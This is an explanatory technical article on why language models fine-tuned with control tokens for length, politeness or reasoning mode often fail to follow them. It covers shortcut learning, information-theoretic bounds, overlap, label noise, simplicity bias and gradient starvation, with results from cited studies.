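# Why Models Fine-Tuned with Control Tokens Learn to Ignore Them, and What Corrects It

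## Control tokens, attribute labels and shortcuts

A control token is a marker, such as "short" or "polite", that a developer places before a language model's input to specify a property of the output. With two such tokens, a single translation model can address a stranger formally and a friend informally. Models learn what the tokens mean through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. If the input texts in those examples already predict which property the output will have, the model can learn to infer the property from the input and largely ignore the token.

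### How a property becomes a token

*FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) represents each training example as a triple (x, y, a), where x is the input, y is the output, and a is the attribute, whichever property of the output the developer wants to control.

The attribute label usually comes from the output itself. For length, the developer can simply count the characters. For less tangible properties, the developer trains a classifier. In their work on search advertisements, Chai and colleagues used a classifier trained on 5,735 hand-labelled ads to sort ads by selling strategy, such as price or location. For overall quality, the label can be a score from a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. Classifiers and reward models make mistakes. The ad classifier reached a macro-F1 of 70% on ads it had not seen (a score, averaged over the categories, that falls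 with both missed and false detections), so some of the tokens in that training set presumably name a strategy the ad doesn't use.

News headlines are a simpler case. A publisher wants short headlines for phones and long ones for desktop screens. Chai and colleagues took 88,596 training headlines and their articles from PENS, a Microsoft News dataset. They counted headlines over 55 characters as "long", which gave 57,351 long headlines and 31,245 short ones.

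The developer now writes each label as a word and puts that word in front of the article, with a separator between them. This word is the control token, c. The model receives the token and the article and has to reproduce the headline that the news outlet actually ran. It does so piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next piece more probable. In symbols, training lowers

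$$-\log p(y \mid c, x)$$

averaged over the examples.

When the model is used, the headline doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to label and the user chooses the token freely. It therefore helps to distinguish the attribute a, which describes the output, from the token c, which describes the request, even though they correspond one-to-one. They always agree in the training set because the developer set c to match a. In use, they agree only if the model follows the request.

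### From politeness to reward scores

The method was developed in machine translation. English "you" can be translated as either the informal German *du* or the polite *Sie*, and in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) aimed to let users choose between them. They used grammar rules to label the German half of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, marking 1.09 million sentences as informal and 0.48 million as polite, and leaving the rest neutral. They put the matching token at the end of the English sentence, whereas later systems mostly put it at the front.

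They marked only half of the labelled sentences with a token, so that the model would still work when nobody supplied one. They also gave neutral sentences a random token at the same rate. A neutral sentence addresses nobody, so the token has no bearing on its translation and the model should ignore it. The random marking taught the model to do so.

The tokens worked well. On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", a request for polite German produced 1,728 polite translations, 208 neutral ones and 64 informal ones. One exception was "You foolish boy", which was translated with *du* forms whichever token the user chose. Sennrich and colleagues explain that neither "boy" nor "foolish" is likely in polite speech. The failure did little harm here, since a respectful version of that sentence would be odd German. But it is an early case of the input overriding the token, which is a fault when the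 request makes sense.

The translation company SYSTRAN adopted the idea the same year for its commercial engine. In a small English-to-Korean test reported in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), the engine produced the right level of politeness for 30 of 44 formal requests and 35 of 44 informal ones. It occasionally copied the token itself into the translation.

Length control also began in 2016, at first without a token. Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, trained on about 3.6 million pairs of a news story's first sentence and its headline. One of their models received the remaining length as an extra input at every decoding step. Another received the desired length once, in the decoder's initial state. Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, specified length with a token.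 They sorted reference summaries into length bins, each with roughly the same number of documents, and in training put the marker for the correct bin before the article. At test time the user could choose any bin.

Fan and colleagues had a second kind of token, which named a person or place that the summary should mention. To make the request "informative", they chose names for training that appeared in the reference summary but not in the summary that an uncontrolled model wrote for the same article. Otherwise the token would often have named something the model was going to mention anyway.

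Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, scaled the approach up to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters, which they trained with "control codes" from the start on 140 gigabytes of text. The codes came from structure already in the data, mainly the source of each text, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and about a satisfied customer under the code for reviews. A further code could set the review's star rating. CTRL could also write from a code alone, with no other clue to the style, whereas the headline model receives a whole article with every request.

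A star rating is close to a quality score. Later work on aligning language models with human preferences used tokens that represent a reward model's score and, at inference, prompted the model with the token for the highest score.

### How people make the request now

Most people who use a model in 2026 control it with written instructions rather than control tokens. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes this as explicit control, in which the user states a condition C in the prompt, such as a humorous tone, and the model should produce text X from p(X|C). The same formula applies when C is a control token. Developers recommend written instructions for controlling style. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for example, says that GPT-6 Astra tends towards lists and tables, and provides a paragraph of instructions to copy for anyone who prefers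 prose.

Control tokens remain more visible in the switches that set how much a model reasons before it answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reasoning model on examples with and without written-out reasoning, using a flag in the user or system message to indicate which kind was wanted. This flag works as a control token, though it isn't called one. Some of the reasoning examples had no flag, because the model reasons by default. Newer open models keep the switch as a setting in the software that formats the conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists such settings for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

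Effort settings replace the on-off switch with a scale. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that OpenAI trained to recognise three reasoning levels, which the developer sets with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. Higher levels lengthen the reasoning on average. Anthropic's *Effort* describes up to five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Even at low effort, Claude still thinks about a sufficiently difficult problem, so the input still affects how much it thinks, but here that is intended. The same page cautions that changing the effort level on Claude Opus 5 does not reliably shorten the visible reply, and tells developers to ask for length in the prompt. OpenAI has a separate verbosity setting for reply length, with three levels, which *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* presents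 as a hint to the model. This setting is the closest modern equivalent of the headline tokens, but it may not reach the model as a token, so the parallel is looser than with Qwen3.

Switches that turn thinking on or off can also fail. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines both modes, with fine-tuning data that included both reasoned and direct responses to reduce "mode confusion". *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models from several providers still write inferential text in their answers with thinking off or at its minimum. Gemini never gave strictly answer-only output, whether the task was yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open-ended. A correlation in the training data between the type of question and the amount of reasoning could produce this behavior, but it is only one of several possible causes.

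### The failure

Someone gives the headline model an article and the control token for a short headline. The model writes a long one because the article resembles those that had long headlines in the training set. It has learned to predict headline length from the article, and that prediction outweighs the token.

The resemblance works as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output in training but not once the usual correlation breaks. In the PENS data, Chai and colleagues found that articles containing "usa today" tend to have long headlines and those containing "petfinder" short ones, though neither phrase indicates what a user with a phone wants to read.

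The failure is often partial. For a story about an earthquake-warning app, the headline model of Chai and colleagues answered the request "short" with "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" That is 62 characters, seven over the limit for "short". Asked for "long", the model wrote 86 characters, so the token had an effect, but too small a one. A human writer's headline for the same story was 34 characters, so a short headline was possible.

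A single headline can't show why the model overshot, so researchers compare two kinds of request. If the reference headline for an article, the one a person wrote, is long, then "long" is a matched request because the token agrees with the attribute of the reference, and "short" is a mismatched one. Chai and colleagues call the two cases factual and counterfactual. For each kind, control accuracy is the share of outputs whose detected attribute matches the token given. A model that looked only at the article could still do well on matched requests, so the mismatched ones are what test whether it follows the token. The headline model did markedly worse on those.

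The last term is "self-generated pair", a training example whose output comes from a model of the same line as the one being trained. Journalists wrote the headlines described so far, but Chai and colleagues also had their fine-tuned model write extra ones, which they added to the training set for a second round. The earthquake headline suggests a problem with such pairs, since it was generated from a request for "short" but is long by the 55-character rule.

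### Uncertainty in bits

We can measure how much an article reveals about the length of its headline, and the example of a coin is enough to explain the measure.

Before a fair coin lands, an observer has no idea which side will come up. Information theory calls the amount of this uncertainty entropy and sets it at 1 bit for a fair coin. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and a biased coin falls somewhere between. For an attribute a with several possible values the formula is

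$$H(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

Now the coin has landed under a cup, and a friend peeks and reports the result. The friend is right nine times in ten, whichever side is up. The observer's average uncertainty after hearing the report is the conditional entropy, here about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the coin and the report is the reduction in uncertainty, about 0.53 bits. It would be 0 bits if the friend guessed at random and 1 bit if the friend were always right.

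For headlines, the label "short" or "long" is the coin and the article is the friend. About 65% of the PENS training headlines are long, which puts the entropy of the label, H(a), at about 0.94 bits. The conditional entropy H(a|x) is the uncertainty about length that remains for somebody who has read the article but not the headline. Their difference is the mutual information,

$$I(a;x) = H(a) - H(a \mid x).$$

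It is zero only if p(a|x) = p(a), which means that every kind of article gets long headlines at the same rate. Chai and colleagues trace the failure to data where this equality does not hold.

In training, the control token is always correct, because the developer copied it from the label. It therefore adds H(a|x) bits of information, the uncertainty about the headline's length a that remains after reading the article x. The better an article predicts the length of its headline, the less information the token adds.

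## Why a model can fit the data without using the control token

Training pushes the model to use the control token only to the extent that the token helps predict the headline. When the labels are exact, the token can improve that prediction by at most H(a|x).

### How much the token can save

Take a model that sees only the article and predicts headlines as well as anyone could, so that its probabilities match the true frequencies p(y|x). Now give it the token "short", and suppose that every label in the training set is correct. The best new prediction drops every headline over 55 characters and scales up the others until they sum to 1:

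$$p(y \mid c, x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)} \quad \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute } a \text{ that } c \text{ names, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The denominator p(a|x), which statisticians call the propensity score, is the share of headlines for this kind of article that have the requested length. If 10% of the headlines are short, the token "short" makes each short headline ten times as probable.

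The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the token lowers it by $-\log_2 p(a \mid x)$ bits on each example. The average of that quantity is H(a|x). With capital letters for the variables, the result is

$$I(Y;C \mid X) = H(C \mid X) - H(C \mid X, Y) = H(A \mid X).$$

The subtracted term is zero because anyone who has the headline can count its characters and work out the token.

| Share of headlines with the usual length | Saving on a usual headline | Saving on an unusual headline | Average saving |
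|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

These savings are totals for a whole headline, so 0.08 bits in a headline of twelve pieces averages less than 0.007 bits per piece, whereas raising the probability of a single name from a quarter to a half saves a full bit. The saving from the control token is also uneven across examples. In the bottom row, about four-fifths of it comes from the one headline in a hundred with the unusual length.

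Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, prove a general version of this result for a language model that receives a separate signal about the text it is about to write. A model that ignores the signal cannot push its loss below H(Y|X), in the notation used here, and can get lower only by making its predictions depend on the signal. They also describe what such a model does instead, which is to infer the signal from the text it already has. In their example, a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit reads a few Reddit-like sentences and continues in that style. The headline model can likewise guess "long" from the article:

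$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\, p(y \mid a, x).$$

If it matters how much the signal reduces the loss, then making the text harder to predict from its context should make the signal more effective. Castillo and colleagues did this by splicing documents together, so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next. Among models with about 400 million parameters, splicing made their model 12.2% more steerable at the strongest setting, with no change in fluency. This support is modest because it comes from one comparison of earlier training runs, and they trained with the signal from the start instead of adding it in fine-tuning.

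For real headlines, Chai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the length from the article alone. It was right on 73% of held-out articles, against 64% for always answering "long". An error rate of 27% implies that H(a|x) is at most 0.84 bits on average, down from about 0.94 without the article. A better classifier might lower this bound. But if 73% is close to the best possible accuracy, H(a|x) is at least 0.54 bits on average, and the token was far from redundant in the average example. Redundancy could then explain the failure only for particular kinds of article.

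### The causal argument

Chai and colleagues explain the failure with an idea from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a different choice. They cite *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), which gives the example of an online forum where every post carries a male or a female icon. A researcher wants to know how the icon affects the number of likes. Each post has two potential outcomes, the likes it would get with each icon, but the researcher sees only one of them.

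If the forum assigned icons by coin flip, the researcher could compare the averages, because the coin flip guarantees ignorability, meaning the icon is statistically independent of the potential outcomes. Now suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. Posts with female icons will then get more likes even if the icon has no effect. Experience is a confounder, a variable that influences both the choice of icon and the number of likes.

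In the headline data, the choice is the length, and the potential outcomes are the short headline and the long headline that an article could have had. News outlets didn't choose lengths at random. Chai and colleagues argue that p(a|x) ≠ p(a) is similar to a violation of ignorability. The article may open "backdoor paths", which are indirect routes that correlate the token with the output. The model can then learn to depend on the article when it should depend on the token.

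The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the model reads the article. Ignorability in its plain form is what a researcher needs when comparing posts without knowing anything about them. A researcher who knows how experienced each user is can compare experienced users with each other, and needs only conditional ignorability: among posts that are alike in X, the icon is independent of the potential outcomes. Feder and colleagues give the proof for a treatment T with potential outcomes Y(a):

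$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X]\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X, T=a]\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=a]\big].$$

The first step only splits an average into groups. The second uses conditional ignorability. The third uses consistency, meaning the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment actually given, and positivity, meaning each treatment sometimes occurs for every value of X. No step requires T to be independent of X. An article can therefore make a long headline much more likely without misleading an ideal predictor that is given the article.

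A model can learn to follow the token under even weaker assumptions than this proof requires. If the labels are exact, every training headline labeled "short" is short, so the best predictor writes a short headline when given that token, wherever the training data includes short ones. A confounder that isn't in the article, such as the editor's taste, could affect which short headline the model learns to write, but not whether it is short.

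The inequality p(a|x) ≠ p(a) is also a poor measure of the danger, and H(a|x) is a better one. If 99% of headlines are long for every kind of article, then p(a|x) = p(a), which would suggest no danger, yet the token saves only 0.08 bits. If half of the articles get short headlines 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, then p(a|x) differs from p(a), which would suggest danger, yet the token saves 0.97 bits.

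Chai and colleagues also predict that models will do badly on rare combinations of article and token. That prediction still holds, but the reasons are a lack of overlap, limited data and how a model comes to rely on one cue over another.

### When one attribute never occurs

Overlap, also called positivity, means here that every kind of article occurs in training with both short and long headlines. It fails if, for example, every training article containing "petfinder" has a short headline. The formula for the best predictor then divides by zero when someone requests a long headline for such an article. A model could follow the length token, or it could write a short headline whenever the article contains "petfinder". Both rules give every training headline for these articles the same probability, so they have the same training loss. They also have the same validation loss if the validation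 set has the same gap.

In a real case from machine translation, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, trained models on proceedings of the European Parliament, with a token for the output language. The training set paired English with French, German and Spanish in both directions, but contained no pairs among those three. For an English sentence, the token supplied about 1.58 bits of information, since the output could be in any of three languages. The output for a French sentence was always English, so the token added no information there. The models had to learn what the German token means from English sentences, but no training example required them to apply it to a French sentence.

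Gu and colleagues varied the training settings and the architecture. Almost all of the models matched the baseline on the translation directions in the training set, but their quality on unseen directions varied widely, and one variant failed completely on them. During training, the researchers also estimated the mutual information between the source language and the output language. As it rose, translation in the unseen directions got worse. Quality in those directions tended to fall even while the trained directions were still improving, so a developer who chose the version with the best ordinary validation score could pick one that was worse at following the token.

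Gu and colleagues point out that maximum-likelihood training, which minimises the loss used here, does nothing to stop a model from learning the link between source and output language. This explanation has become common. *LCS* (2024) lists seven studies that connect output in the wrong language to such correlations in the training data.

Missing overlap doesn't make failure certain. Some of the models that Gu and colleagues trained could translate between unseen language pairs, though usually less well than by going through English. *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2021) starts from a model trained only on German to English and English to French, so the input language always determined the output language and the token added no information. This model failed to translate German into French. Adding a task in which the model restored corrupted sentences raised its German-to-French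 score to 31.1 BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations. Restoring a German sentence means writing German, so German inputs now occurred with two output languages, though still never with French. The model had apparently learned a general rule for the token and extended it to a pairing absent from training.

Sometimes a pairing is absent for a good reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that when a propensity score is exactly 0 or 1, the outcome that never happens is philosophically difficult to think about. One dataset Chai and colleagues used contains meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the reviews of a conference paper. One of its tokens requests a sentence about the rebuttal process. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that this category may not suit every meta-review and that forcing the model to write such a sentence may produce something untrue.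 The polite version of "You foolish boy" is a milder example. More data would not necessarily fill gaps like these, and a model that ignores the token may be giving the better answer.

### When it occurs too rarely

Complete gaps are less common than thin coverage, and text makes thin coverage likely. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a tension between two conditions of causal inference, conditional ignorability and overlap. The more a researcher records about each case, the more plausible conditional ignorability becomes, because fewer confounders remain hidden. But the extra detail also makes the treatment closer to perfectly predictable, at least for some groups. An article is a very detailed record that may reveal the outlet, the section and the subject, which together can almost determine the length of the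 headline.

D'Amour and colleagues define a stricter condition, under which every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. They prove that no classifier can then predict the treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η, so a classifier's accuracy gives only an upper bound on η. An accuracy of 99% would mean that η is at most 0.01, while the 73% accuracy on headlines means only that η is at most 0.27. That bound is compatible with ample coverage of every kind of article, but also with a small group of articles in which short headlines almost never occur.

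The PENS training headlines pair each article with the single headline that ran. Strictly speaking, then, no individual article shows overlap, and the model has to learn from similar ones. Suppose that the training set has 1,000 articles of one kind. If half of their headlines are short, the model has 500 examples of how to write a short headline for such an article. If 1% are short, it has ten. The same problem appears in the formula that D'Amour and colleagues give for the lowest achievable variance when estimating an average treatment effect. The formula contains the term

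$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(Y(1) \mid X)}{e(X)},$$

where e(X) is the propensity score of the treatment. Lowering e(X) from 0.5 to 0.01 makes this term fifty times larger. The formula concerns averages rather than neural networks, but it reflects the same shortage of examples.

If only ten short headlines among 1,000 distinguish "follow the token" from "write what such articles usually get", the two rules have almost the same loss. An optimiser with unlimited data and time would still find the better rule, but real training stops early, and the rule it reaches first may depend on which cue is easier to learn.

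The headline model of Chai and colleagues is a useful test because its labels came from counting characters, so they were exact. Given enough data and overlap, an ideal predictor would have satisfied every request. The actual model satisfied 89.6% of matched requests and 64.1% of mismatched ones. A model that ignored the token would write the same headline for both requests and satisfy exactly one of them, so the two percentages would add up to 100. Here they add up to about 154, so the model did use the token. It also missed the target length in about 10% of matched requests, where the article and the token agreed. Wrong labels can't explain the gap between the two percentages, so the remaining explanations are missing overlap, limited data and the model's preference among cues.

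### When the labels are wrong

When some labels are wrong, even an ideal predictor will often produce output that doesn't match the control token. Suppose the developer can't count characters and relies on a tag that is right 90% of the time, for short and long headlines alike. In a set of 1,000 articles of a kind for which 5% of headlines are truly short, the tag marks 45 of the 50 short headlines as "short", along with 95 of the 950 long ones. Only 45 of the 140 headlines with the token "short", or 32%, are then actually short.

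A model that fits this data perfectly will reproduce the proportion, so it will write a long headline 68% of the time when asked for a short one. When asked for a long headline, it will comply more than 99% of the time, because 855 of the 860 headlines tagged "long" really are long. The model therefore does well on matched requests and badly on mismatched ones, as a model that relies on a shortcut would, even though it uses its token as well as possible.

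If π is the true share of short headlines and r is the accuracy of the tag, the share of "short" requests that the ideal model satisfies is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-r)(1-\pi)}.$$

With r fixed at 90%, the result depends heavily on π:

| Truly short headlines | Headlines tagged "short" | Share of those that are short |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
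| 50% | 50% | 90% |

The model produces the wrong length most of the time whenever the requested length is rarer than the tag's errors. When 50% of headlines are short, the same error rate does little damage. Errors also limit how much the token can reduce the loss, since the headline no longer determines the token exactly. When 5% of headlines are short, the possible reduction falls from 0.29 bits to 0.12.

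Researchers first worked out this effect for image generators. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that the images carrying a noisy label are a mixture of the true classes, weighted by the probability of each class given that label, and that a diffusion model trained in the usual way learns this mixture. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) reports the corresponding result for an older type of image generator. The headline model receives an article as well as a label, so its mixture varies with the kind of article, and the damage is greatest for kinds of article where the requested length is rare.

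The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for short and long headlines, whatever the article, which may not be true of real classifiers. If a classifier missed some short headlines but never tagged a long one "short", every headline tagged "short" would be short, and the ideal model would write short headlines when given that tag. Long headlines wrongly tagged "short" cause the problem, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how common they are for a given kind of article.

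Chai and colleagues note that wrongly labelled examples are likely to have low propensity scores, so resampling that favours rare pairings will also multiply the errors. In the example with 5% short headlines, 68% of the "short" tags are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the "long" tags. Collecting more data tagged the same way would not help, because the model would only estimate more precisely that 32% of "short" tags are correct.

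## Which of two correlated cues a model learns

The headline model of Chai and colleagues has two cues to a headline's length: the control token, which is always right in training, and the article, which is much less reliable. Experiments on shortcuts show that which cue a model learns depends not only on how predictive each cue is, but also on how easily the model can read it and how much fine-tuning can change the model. If only predictiveness mattered, the headline model would rarely ignore the token.

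### A weaker cue can win if it is easier to read

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial classification tasks with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right less often. They could then amplify the shortcut's signal without making it more predictive.

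Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, since two imperfect cues together can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as large as the other cue's, their networks relied on it more than that classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse.

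A cue's predictivity can also affect its availability. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), making a shortcut more predictive raised its measured availability. An article that strongly predicts headline length may therefore be an easier cue to learn from.

None of this explains yet why models fine-tuned with control tokens learn to ignore them. A control token is always right, and it is easy to find because it is a single word in a fixed place, so it seems to be the stronger cue.

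### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and often never learn the complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier needs. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one straight cut separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the classifier needs four cuts, so the banded cue is more complex even though it predicts the class just as well.

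Suppose a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with two cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A single cut separates the classes along the simple cue, while the classes form three bands along the other. After training, the weights on the simple cue are provably larger than those on the banded cue by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the banded cue hardly move from their random starting values.

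Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple and complex cues separately, giving each example the values from another example. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. Scrambling all the complex cues, as many as 249 of them, did not change their predictions. Yet the networks could learn the complex cues, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

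In a further test, the simple cue could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while every seven-band cue could classify all of them. The networks still used the simple cue alone and got about 95% of new examples right. Their accuracy on the training set was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a seven-band cue that fit them.

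These are extreme results from tasks designed to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. We can't measure the simplicity of a cue like "articles like this get long headlines" by counting straight pieces.

### Gradient starvation

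Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named gradient starvation, a mechanism that could make a model learn one cue at the expense of another. In gradient starvation, the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training adjusts the weights according to it.

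*Gradient Starvation* (2020) works this out for cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use. With two classes, let m be the margin by which the network's score favours the correct class. The loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start, the margin m is near 0, so every example contributes a gradient of about 0.5. The network begins to learn both cues, but it learns the easier one faster. Once that cue alone has raised the margin to 5, the gradient is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The second cue occurs in the same examples, so its training signal has shrunk by the same factor, even though the cue is as informative as before and the network has barely learned it.

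The paper's main theorem expresses this as

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the second. Making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network that is nearly linear in its weights, two classes, and two features whose learning is coupled. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem doesn't say which of them matters more.

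The same paper includes a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by learning to follow the arrows, and after that the book provides almost no further signal for learning chess.

How far would this go with headlines? Suppose that the model makes a single choice between short and long, and that it has already learned to predict the length from the article as well as possible. If a share p of similar articles get the usual length, each usual headline leaves a gradient of 1 − p and each unusual one a gradient of p. The average signal for learning the token is then

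$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The signal is 0.5 when the article gives no information about the headline's length, 0.18 when 90% of headlines have the usual length, and 0.02 when 99% do. In the last case the signal is 96% smaller than in the first, and half of what remains comes from the 1% of headlines with an unusual length.

Starvation is complete only if the article cue leaves no errors. This happens when the data lack overlap, because then no headline breaks the pattern. It can also happen when the model memorises the exceptions, as the networks of Shah and colleagues apparently did. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset risks such memorisation, even if the data contain some short headlines of every kind.

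Evidence from more realistic data fits this account but does not prove it. *Gradient Starvation* reports on a network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The network was right on 94.6% of photographs overall, but on only 40.4% in the group where it did worst. A shortage of examples could also explain much of that gap.

The paper's test with coloured digits is weaker evidence than it first appears. The network scored 23.7% on test images that reversed the link between colour and label, against 73% for a network trained and tested on grey digits. But in the training images, colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time and shape only 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even an ideal predictor would have followed the colour when the two disagreed.

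### What the pretrained model can already read

The networks in these experiments mostly learned from scratch. A fine-tuned language model already knows a great deal about text, which changes which cues are easy to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a finding by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

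More pretraining can shift a model's preference from a surface feature to a grammatical one. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs on versions of the language model RoBERTa, using data that either kind of feature could explain. All versions represented both kinds, even those with relatively little pretraining, but the models began to favour the grammatical feature only with more than a billion words of pretraining. A model can therefore represent a cue without using it. The preference varied a good deal from one pair of features to another.

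Similar preferences appear without fine-tuning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports tests in which two GPT-3 models saw examples in their prompts whose labels fit two features equally well. Both models usually followed a sentence's sentiment rather than its length. When the two features were word overlap and meaning, the instruction-tuned model tended to follow meaning, while the original model tended to follow word overlap.

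A larger experiment from 2026 compared 37 features of text. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two classes that always differed in two features at once, such as Spanish code against English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. They used the results for 663 pairs of features to give each feature a strength rating, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two ratings correctly predicted which feature the model would learn in 92.4% of pairs left out of the calculation.

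The strongest features included the language of a passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout. False statements and flattery were among the weakest. A feature's strength correlated closely with how much it changed the model's internal activations just before the answer (rank correlation 0.85). The correlation was weaker (0.63) when those changes were averaged over the whole passage.

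Two of the findings are relevant to control tokens. Fixed marks, such as one planted word, were often stronger in fine-tuning than the activations suggested. When the prompt named the intended feature, fine-tuning usually moved towards it. A token that already has a meaning to the model, such as "short", might therefore work better than an arbitrary new symbol. The findings deserve some caution because AI tools did most of the work, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

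### When a token wins

*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on data contamination, provides the clearest case of a single token outweighing everything else in the input. It examines LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of those matrices sets how much capacity the fine-tuning adds. The researchers inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class only, so that the insertion was enough to identify the class.

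Adding one date to each text was enough to determine almost all of the model's predictions. Without the date, the model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test texts to the first class and 10,997 to the second. After training with a date tied to the first class, it assigned 24,686 texts to that class when every test text contained a date. When the date was tied to the second class instead, it assigned 24,488 to the second.

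Here the token was an unwanted shortcut, whereas a control token is the cue the developer wants the model to use. The result shows that fine-tuning doesn't generally make models overlook a single token in a long text. If the token is reliable and the alternative is to judge a whole review, the model can learn to rely almost entirely on the token.

A higher rank, which adds capacity, made a small model rely more on inserted tokens when each text had one, but usually reduced the reliance when half of the texts of one class had many. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between test sets with and without the tokens. For their smallest model, reliance fell from 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64 on film reviews, but stayed near 10 points at every rank on common-sense questions, so the benefit of a higher rank depends on the task.

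Longer training helped, but they conclude that it doesn't solve the problem. At rank 1, training for 30,000 steps instead of 500 cut the same model's gap from 20.1 points to 5.3. These results don't show whether a higher rank would make a headline model follow its token more closely.

A model can also follow a prompt's form over its content. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples that linked a subject to a fact about it, such as a city to its country. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of its parts of speech. The wording was deliberately neutral, similar to "X has an association with Y". They then tested the models with the usual pattern for each fact and with a pattern borrowed from another type.

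| Change to the prompt (13-billion-parameter model) | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

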